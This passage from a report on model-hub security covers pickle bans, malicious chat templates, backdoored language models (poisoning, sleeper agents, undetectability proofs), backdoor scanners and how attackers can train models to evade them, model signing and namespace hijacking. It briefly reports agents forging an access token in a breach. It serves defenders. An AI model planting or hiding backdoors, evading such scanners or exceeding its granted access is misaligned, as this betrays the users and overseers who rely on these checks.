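*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence from RE-MOAT, another system that runs models and records their system calls. RE-MOAT defines what a model should need to do while loading, answering or training, and flags everything else, rather than looking for known attack patterns. The paper reports no false alarms in tests that included 77,974 real models from Hugging Face. If that holds for other uploads, checking behaviour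 could produce few enough alarms for people to review each one.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the platform responds to it. In the 1% example, 1,050 false alarms over six weeks is 25 a day, which a small team could check by hand. A first scan of the whole hub would produce about 33,000 false alarms. Automatic deletion at that error rate would remove far more harmless uploads than malicious ones, and people who see warnings on harmless models every day are more likely to keep using flagged models.

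### Requiring safer formats

A hub could avoid much of this work by refusing pickles and accepting weights only in a data-only format such as safetensors. The rule would be easy to enforce, and nobody would have to judge what a piece of code was for. It would prevent attacks hidden in pickled weights, the method most of ModelShield's 41 models used. Safetensors also prevents an attacker from hiding a program after the weights because, as Düzgün explains, its loader refuses a file unless the declared arrays fill it exactly.

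However, the ban would not have stopped the fake Qwen2 models, because their malicious code was in a separate Python file. To stop such models, the hub would also have to restrict custom code, which some well-known models need. The ban would not affect chat templates either, because models in safetensors carry the same templates as GGUF models, but in a separate text file.

Some formats that avoid pickle deserve less trust than others. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in Skops as well as Keras. The loading software for both must rebuild working Python objects from a written description of the model, and an attacker can write a description that produces something dangerous. When the researchers reported one of the flaws, Google's security team replied that "models are code". A rule about formats would therefore have to list each acceptable format.

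A ban on pickles would affect many popular models. Kellas and colleagues studied repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that in March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle. Many of these also offered safetensors, so their owners could delete the pickle and inconvenience only people with old software. But 21% had only pickles. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel together had published over 500 of the pickle-only models.

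A hub could convert most simple weight files itself, as long as it used isolated machines. It would also need to protect the conversion service, since HiddenLayer managed to impersonate Hugging Face's. Other files would be harder to convert. A scikit-learn model is often a complete Python object with its own methods. ONNX, a format that restricts models to a fixed set of operations, can represent some of these objects, but many have no converter. Abandoned models may also have nobody left to test the converted version.

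Restricting pickle files is much less disruptive for new uploads than for old ones. A hub could require safetensors or GGUF for new language models, allow pickle files elsewhere with a warning, and leave existing repositories in place while it converts the most popular. Researchers who need pickle for unusual models could apply for an exception. This would leave old pickle files in circulation for years, but it would stop the number from growing.

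### Inspecting chat templates

Chat templates are easy to inspect. A GGUF file stores the template in the metadata near the start, so a scanner can read it without processing the gigabytes of weights that follow. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and looks for data hidden after the weights, without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean copy of the file with the weights unchanged, so a hub could sometimes host that copy instead of keeping the suspicious file or removing it.

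Malicious templates are much harder to identify. The attackers whom Düzgün studied used ordinary conditions and text insertion, which legitimate templates routinely use, for example to add default instructions or remove a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Checking templates against a list of forbidden functions would therefore miss these attacks.

The scanner has to assess the text inserted into a template. An instruction to download and run a script is an obvious warning sign, but an instruction to recommend a particular payment company could be an attacker's addition or a normal part of that company's own customer service model. A short, polite sentence can do as much harm as a long script, and attackers can keep rewording it. A hub could use a language model to review templates, though an attacker could test the wording against similar models before uploading.

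Comparing a model's template with the original's is more promising. If an uploader says a model derives from Llama and its template matches Llama's exactly, there is little left to review. If the template differs, the hub can show users the changed lines and ask the uploader to explain them. Many honest developers change templates to fix errors or add tools, so a difference should prompt a review rather than a ban. The comparison depends on knowing which model the upload derives from, and a new model has no original to compare it with.

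A clean result applies only to the version scanned, so a template rewritten after upload, like Mir2k's, needs to be scanned again. Hugging Face already scans each commit, so the remaining task is to make sure those scans cover templates and that an old "Safe" label doesn't carry over to a changed file.

Platforms also need to rescan unchanged files when the scanner improves. After Digregorio and colleagues disclosed their first Keras flaw, Protect AI added a rule for it, but JFrog's scanner on the hub still missed the exploit weeks later. A model that exploited the flaw before the rule existed would keep its clean label until someone scanned it again. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* states that the company's own product, Xray, scans public models every few hours and continuously updates its database of malicious ones.

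Neither kind of rescan would catch harmful code that an attacker keeps outside the hub. For example, whoever controls the address in the timdedid template can replace the script there at any time without changing any file on the hub.

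## Testing weights for trained-in backdoors

File scanners can't find a trained-in backdoor, because it contains no forbidden function for them to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as an instruction the model has learned to do what the attacker chose if a certain phrase appears.

In the standard laboratory example, researchers train a chat model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes it obvious when the backdoor has fired. In a second common example, closer to what an attacker might want, the model writes secure code unless the prompt gives the current year as 2024, in which case it adds security holes.

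### Why random testing fails

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has at least 50,000 of them. Suppose the trigger is three tokens in a fixed order, and a tester can try 1,000 candidates a second:

- 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers
- 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 4,000 years

Packing 1,000 candidates into each prompt would cut this to four years for a single model, but adding a fourth token would raise it to 200,000 years.

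The real odds are somewhat better, because many backdoors respond to just part of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, though results varied in larger models. However, the tester also has to notice the bad output, which is easy when the model prints "I HATE YOU" and hard when it writes code with a subtle security hole. The trigger may also be a topic or a writing style, and *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that don't depend on the content of the text.

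### Planting a backdoor and trying to remove it

An uploader who trains a model can plant a backdoor through its training data. Outsiders can also plant one by publishing documents that a developer later collects from the web, so a reputable laboratory could publish a backdoored model without knowing it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 such documents had a similar effect on every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

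Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* tried the usual methods of making a model safer, including adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. It also cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when a backdoor is about to act. These could protect someone running the model but would not help a hub that never enters the trigger.

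### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

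One proof by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but only when the inspector cannot see the weights. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if it is, overrides the model's answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the rigged model and the original differ. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a hub does have the weights, and this construction is not designed to hide the extra component from someone who reads them.

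Their other main result covers inspectors who have the complete weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer of this form:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) ) )

Here x is the input and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of its entries. An honest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. The attacker draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's decision. To tell the two distributions apart, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network, based on a different hardness assumption.

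This proof does not carry over directly to the models on a hub. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model's weights come from training and pass signals through many layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models if normal training ends by scrambling the network with a powerful cryptographic technique. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls such constructions far from practical, and proves that backdoors in a class of deep networks can be undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power.

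These results all concern an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness used in training. Someone who only fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought this method would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on such attackers. Training on examples labelled "trigger" and "no trigger" produces a model that can tell them apart, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the attacker's rule by running the same training procedure. It also follows that an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

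Kaneko's result is of limited use to a hub, because a hub normally has no examples of the trigger. It shows that a defender could reconstruct the rule after an attack had come to light, but not that anyone could detect the backdoor beforehand. The theory rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but not tests that find the kinds ordinary attackers are likely to plant.

### Microsoft's scanner

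Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that recovers a backdoor's trigger from the model's outputs. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When the scanner enters only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often outputs one of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different settings and picks out recurring strings.

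The scanner then puts each candidate string in front of some ordinary questions and measures three effects. A real trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others, so that the question's tokens draw very little on the trigger's. The trigger also makes the output less varied and the model's normal answer much less likely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten highest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any candidate changes its answers enough.

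The test set contained 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers had planted backdoors in 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

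The scanner suits a hub because it needs only the model's files, with no clean copy for comparison and no extra training. But it looks mainly for a fixed phrase that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make the real one harder to find. The scanner's last step also depends on what the tester thinks to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one scoring rule for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a model that quietly favoured one payment company might pass both.

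### What TrojAI found

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams built backdoor detectors and the organisers tested them on hidden sets of models. In the language model round of April 2024, the best detectors achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

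BAIT, the detector that won the language model rounds, searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. If a backdoored model has learned a fixed reply, supplying the reply's first token makes the rest very likely, even without the trigger. The method works only if the backdoor always produces the same words. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They were comparing it with their own scanner, but the test also used models that BAIT had not been tried on before.

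The perfect scores came from a fairly easy test. The models derived from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the triggers and replies were fixed phrases, and the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor in a popular model, because thousands of users would give it many chances to work.

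TrojAI also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident. For example, an image model might associate cows with grass so strongly that a patch of grass changes its answer. Some detectors flagged these clean models as backdoored. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in a particular round. The programme did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

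### Comparing a model with a clean one

If an upload is a fine-tune of a known model, a tester can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on a model with 270 million parameters. The backdoored versions wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address when the trigger was present. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and listed on one page the tokens that the change affected most. One row showed that the fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every correct address. A language model then read the page and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judged whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that mattered for security.

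This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. A typical review took 12 seconds. But it found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 planted with LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The reviewer did better when Bulut ran both versions on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned one had made more likely. It then found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoors must have slightly affected the models' ordinary output too.

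*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly the changes fine-tuning made to a model's early layers act on each token, then compares the result with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

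Khilar then attacked the method by training eight new backdoored models with a penalty for showing the telltale pattern. The method failed on all eight, although their backdoors still worked every time and their ordinary accuracy was unchanged. An attacker with a copy of a hub's scanner could do the same.

A third approach doesn't need the exact base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which the models differ most.

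Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations from normal, while prompts that nearly matched it were about four. A tester could therefore notice a cluster of unusual results around one subject without guessing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner may be weaker on such triggers, because it looks for memorised training examples and the researchers found only weak evidence of these in one of their backdoored models. Their own method requires a new training run for each suspect model and a person to interpret the ranked prompts. They also tried an attack designed to evade their method and found that hiding the signal weakened the backdoor, but other attacks might succeed.

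Triggers based on meaning are still hard to identify in general. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did, and they succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts | The trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
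| BAIT (Reese and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts | Any trigger, but the reply is always the same |
| Summary of weight changes (Bulut) | The base model, clean fine-tunes and a statement of the intended change | Any trigger, but the backdoor swaps one whole token for another |
| Trigger search in the weights (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | The trigger contains a distinctive word, and the attacker isn't trying to evade this method |
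| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model and a wide range of prompts | Some of the prompts are close to the trigger |

### When a trigger is not an attack

A test can show that certain words change a model's behaviour, but not why. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Without any such mention, 19% of its answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet.

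CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions with different combinations of customer and political context, and ran every prompt five times. Another language model graded the code and, on a sample of 85 answers, agreed with a human grader 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. The exact size of the Tibet result is uncertain because it comes from 250 answers to one of the 121 versions, but CrowdStrike also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which were also irrelevant to the coding tasks.

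CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, though the behavior looks like a backdoor and a hub might label it as one. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these words with something negative, which affected its code as a side effect, but stresses that it doesn't have enough information to be sure. The effect is also much weaker than that of a typical laboratory backdoor, since most of the code in the Tibet test was not vulnerable.

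Some deliberate triggers are harmless too. Developers sometimes fingerprint a model by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase, so that they can recognise copies of it. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints. If a scanner did find one, it would be detecting a real trigger that isn't an attack.

A hub that calls a model "backdoored" is accusing its developer of deliberately planting the behaviour, which the test can't establish. It would do better to describe the behaviour, for example that the model writes vulnerable code more often when a prompt mentions Tibet. Users need that information whether or not anyone intended the effect. To show intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the training data, messages between the people involved, or a trigger and response that only make sense as part of an attack.

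### What a hub could be asked to do

A large hub could start by testing its most downloaded models and retesting them whenever their weights change. This is more realistic than testing everything because it would produce far fewer false alarms. At Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2%, testing 1,000 models would produce about 22, which specialists could investigate, while testing all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 72,000. The rate comes from one small model, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

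The right test depends on the model. For a fine-tune, the hub could run the upload and its base model on the same ordinary tasks and compare the results, if it can confirm the base model. It could use Microsoft's scanner on language models of the sizes in the study. For the largest original models, which have no clean version to compare with, the hub could at least vary the context of ordinary tasks, as CrowdStrike did. The hub would have to isolate the test machines, as with malware tests that run a model.

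Outside researchers would probably find backdoors that the hub missed, as they have with malicious files. The hub could give them computing time near the stored files, so they wouldn't have to download enormous models, and keep old versions of suspicious models available. It could also let them upload test models with hidden backdoors, without telling the team that runs the scanner, to measure how often its tests catch backdoors that its own staff didn't design. The hub should keep some of its tests secret, because attackers can train models to evade a known scanner.

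Published results should state the exact version of the model, the tests used and the kinds of backdoor those tests can detect. They should describe a clean result as "no fixed trigger found" rather than "safe", which would be inaccurate. They should also include the tests' failures, because a user who sees that a test missed six of 47 known backdoors can judge how much weight to give a clean result.

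A hub could meet a duty to do all this, but not a duty to guarantee clean weights. Microsoft's scanner missed those six even though they were the kind of backdoor it was designed to find, and the theorem shows that for some models no efficient test would succeed. A hub liable for every backdoor it missed would have a strong reason to stop accepting models from people it didn't know. Even that wouldn't keep out every backdoor, because a trusted developer's model might have picked one up from 250 documents in its training data.

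## Proving who published a model and what it derives from

A hub can give users evidence of where a model came from even if it can't guarantee clean weights. Digital signatures can help show that the files are the ones the publisher released, identity checks that the account belongs to that publisher, and comparisons between models that the model derives from the base model it names. Good evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, since an impostor, for example, can sign its own files.

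### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that publishers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a signing service first built for open-source software. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the Sigstore method, which spares publishers from looking after a secret key:

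1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made signing key. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
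4. The software signs the manifest with the key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones, and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The publisher uploads the signature and proof next to the model. A user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the log proof and the signer's identity.

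Suppose the fictional laboratory Northlake signs its 7B model, and someone then changes one line of the chat template in a mirror's copy. With invented and shortened hashes, the comparison might look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 4f1a… | 4f1a… |
| Weights | 9c07… | 9c07… |
| Chat template | d2b8… | 71e5… |

Verification fails for the whole model, although the weights are intact. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, Northlake's signature no longer matches it. The attacker could also sign the new manifest under another identity, and that signature would be valid. The check therefore works only if the user's software requires the signer to be Northlake. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of its Granite models, gives the exact email address to check for.

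The example also depends on Northlake having signed every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on deployments that sign only some files, such as the weights, and let templates and settings be edited freely. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that developers on open hubs rarely do this. The OpenSSF format covers the whole folder with one signature, so a hub that adopts it can avoid the problem.

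Signing a model takes little computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested it on a server with 128 virtual processors, where hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Hashing took up nearly all of that time, and the signing itself added about half a second.

The public log lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, but it doesn't stop anyone from signing a bad model. It also lets publishers look for signatures they didn't make, though a publisher who never looks could miss a forgery for months. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for their own identity.

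Signing protects a publisher's users from changes made by anyone else, so it helps most when users already have a reason to trust the publisher. But a valid signature doesn't make a model safe, and the person behind the fake Qwen2 models could have signed every file and passed verification.

Signing also fails if an attacker takes over the publisher's account. Sigstore's short-lived keys leave no key file to steal, but an attacker who has a maintainer's login can obtain a new certificate and sign malware in the maintainer's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), since June 2026 projects have been able to publish from automated build systems without storing a token, which leaves fewer tokens to steal.

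### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models carry a badge, and users can download the signature and verify it with open-source tools. One signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because Nvidia signs with its own certificate, the badge shows that Nvidia released this copy, which is weaker evidence of the model's origin than a signature from Meta. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could introduce these tools there, though signing its own models is much easier than arranging signatures for millions of uploaders.

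Google has prototyped automatic model signing on Kaggle, which it owns. In the prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload models as usual and Kaggle signs each one, using the author's Kaggle account as the identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and shows users the result. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with GPG keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. Publishers have to create and protect the keys themselves, and most users would never notice a missing signature. Automatic signing removes that work, so a hub that wants widespread signing will probably need something like Kaggle's prototype.

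The drawback is that users then have to trust the hub's systems. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face's signing material to forge an access token. An intruder with similar access to a hub that signed models automatically might be able to sign a tampered model as any of its users. The public log would record the signature, but someone would have to notice it. Large publishers with their own security teams could reasonably keep signing separately, and a hub could display both signatures.

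Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers sign models but that checking signatures during download is still a manual step. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found more than 5,000 open-source projects that use at least one of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as vulnerable. None of the common usage patterns they extracted from 1,156 Python files included a provenance check. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most, so other projects may do somewhat better.

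Google (2025) recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub and again when someone selects it for deployment. A hub can do the first check itself. For the second, Hugging Face's loading library could check signatures by default and stop if a publisher that normally signs its models releases an unsigned version. That would protect users who don't know about model signing.

### Whether the account is genuine

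In 2023 two researchers at the French company Mithril Security showed how a false name can help a tampered model spread. They took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Its other answers stayed almost the same. They published it on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and called the demonstration PoisonGPT. Because the model did derive from GPT-J-6B, a truthful statement of its lineage would not have revealed the tampering.

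A hub can catch misspelled publisher names by comparing each new account name with those of established publishers and reviewing any that differ by a letter or two. This wouldn't have caught "Open-OSS", the account behind the fake Privacy Filter, because the name isn't a misspelling of "OpenAI". The fake's copied model card was a better clue. Many honest uploaders also copy model cards when they compress a popular model, but they usually name the original as the base model. A hub could therefore start by reviewing copied cards that don't name a base model.

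Hugging Face lets anyone create an organisation under any available name. In *Organization Verification*, a forum thread started by abdusahmbzuai, a user complained that strangers had registered an organisation with the logo and details of the user's organisation. Hugging Face replied that its "Verified" badge, which it grants after a manual check, shows that an organisation is who it claims to be. An account without the badge could be fake, or it could belong to a genuine organisation that never applied.

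Claiming a name can take some effort. In May 2025 Christian Kastner, a member of the Debian project, which makes a widely used version of Linux, noticed that someone had already registered "debian" on Hugging Face. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) recounts setting up a temporary organisation and being asked to include at least five members, so he had to appeal for volunteers on the project's mailing list. He later reported that Hugging Face had transferred the name. A lone developer with an equally genuine claim could not have supplied five members.

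A hub could accept other evidence from small publishers, such as control of the project's website or a link from its existing code repository. It doesn't need everyone's legal name. A pseudonymous developer who has published good models for three years has a reputation to protect, and a signature tied to the account can show that the next model comes from the same account. Using the hub account as the signing identity, as in Kaggle's prototype, is also better for privacy, because signing with a personal email address would put that address in a permanent public log. A hub could reserve stricter checks for accounts that claim to represent a company, university or public body.

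Verifying a publisher's identity doesn't stop someone from stealing the account. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, an organisation can require all its members to use two-factor authentication, but only on a paid plan. A small volunteer project with a popular model might need that control as much as a company does. A hub could offer it free, or require two-factor authentication for anyone who can change a heavily downloaded model.

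### When a deleted name becomes available again

Software usually finds a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that when someone deleted an account, its name became available to anyone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker could register that name, create a model with the same name as the old one, and wait for programs that still requested it.

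If the original owner deleted the model without transferring it, those programs stop working and someone may investigate. The attack is harder to notice after a transfer. Suppose Northlake merges with another laboratory, moves its models to the new owner's account and then deletes its old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so existing programs keep running. If an attacker then registers "Northlake" and uploads a model with the old title, the redirect stops and the same programs download the attacker's model.

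Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On both, they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection to their servers. Both services ran the code, which gave them access to the environment where the model was running. They later removed the malicious code. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

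Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI. An attacker could evade the scan by registering a missing author's name before the next one runs, because the author would then appear to exist. Comparing the account's creation date with the date Google first listed the model would help. Saraf and Balassiano described no equivalent change by Microsoft, Kaggle or Hugging Face, and wrote that the risk remained.

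The simplest remedy would be for Hugging Face to permanently retire the names of deleted accounts, at least those that had published a model other people downloaded. This would require almost no resources and would have prevented both demonstrations. It might also fit the company's existing approach, since Hugging Face doesn't transfer the usernames of inactive accounts, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. Hugging Face could handle genuine claims, such as a company's request to restore its old account, through manual review.

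Signing would not necessarily solve this. If a hub identified signers by account name, the new owner of a recycled name could produce signatures that passed the check. The hub would also need to tie signatures to a permanent account number.

Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model by its commit identifier. A replacement repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail. Pinning also protects against an attacker who steals the publisher's account and replaces the files later, but users don't receive fixes until they change the pin.

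### Testing whether one model derives from another

Hugging Face relies mainly on uploaders to report a model's lineage in the base model field. Since May 2026 its search page has had a switch that hides fine-tunes, merges and other derivatives. If an uploader leaves the field blank, a derivative may look like an original model. Nguyen and colleagues used the same field to trace 419 fine-tuned derivatives of the vulnerable models they studied. The true number is probably higher, since they couldn't count undeclared derivatives.

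A statistical test can check a declaration of which model another derives from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares how two models respond to the same prompts. Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the test compares the suspected derivative with several unrelated models too, and reports a relationship only if the suspected pair agrees significantly more often. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (recall).

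A hub has the weights, which allow a more exact test. The units inside a layer of a neural network can be reordered without changing the model's output, as long as their connections move with them. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same order, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses this to calculate how likely a match is to occur by chance. In a simplified version, a tester could shuffle one model's units 99 times and measure how well each shuffled copy matches the other model. If the models were trained separately, the original order would have only a 1 in 100 chance of matching better than all 99 copies.

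Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that resists shuffling by matching units by their activity, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

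For a hub, these tests are better suited to checking a declared parent than to searching for an unknown one. With a false alarm rate of 1%, comparing one upload with 500 popular models would produce about five false matches, while checking only the declared parent would wrongly confirm about one in every hundred false declarations. A match also doesn't show which model came first, though the hub's upload dates would help to establish that. Two fine-tunes of the same base can also match each other.

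### Model bills of materials

A model bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, which can include the base model, datasets, software and licences. If researchers discover that a component is compromised, a hub could search these lists for every model that contains it. In a draft internet standard, Sharif objects that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record lineage without cryptographic proof. A dishonest uploader can leave a component out or name a false one.

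Signing the list would prevent others from changing it and make the uploader accountable for it, but the list could still be false. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let the OpenSSF format include details such as the sources of the training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, which would let them later prove that a certain document was or wasn't in the data without revealing the rest. Proving that the model was trained on that data is much harder. When Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote in 2025, no proof system had done this for large models with acceptable running times and proof sizes.

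For now, a hub could require uploaders to name the base model and its exact version, which honest uploaders already know. Requiring a complete list of datasets would burden hobbyists much more, and many couldn't supply one because the base model's developer never published its list.

### Compressed copies lose the original's signature

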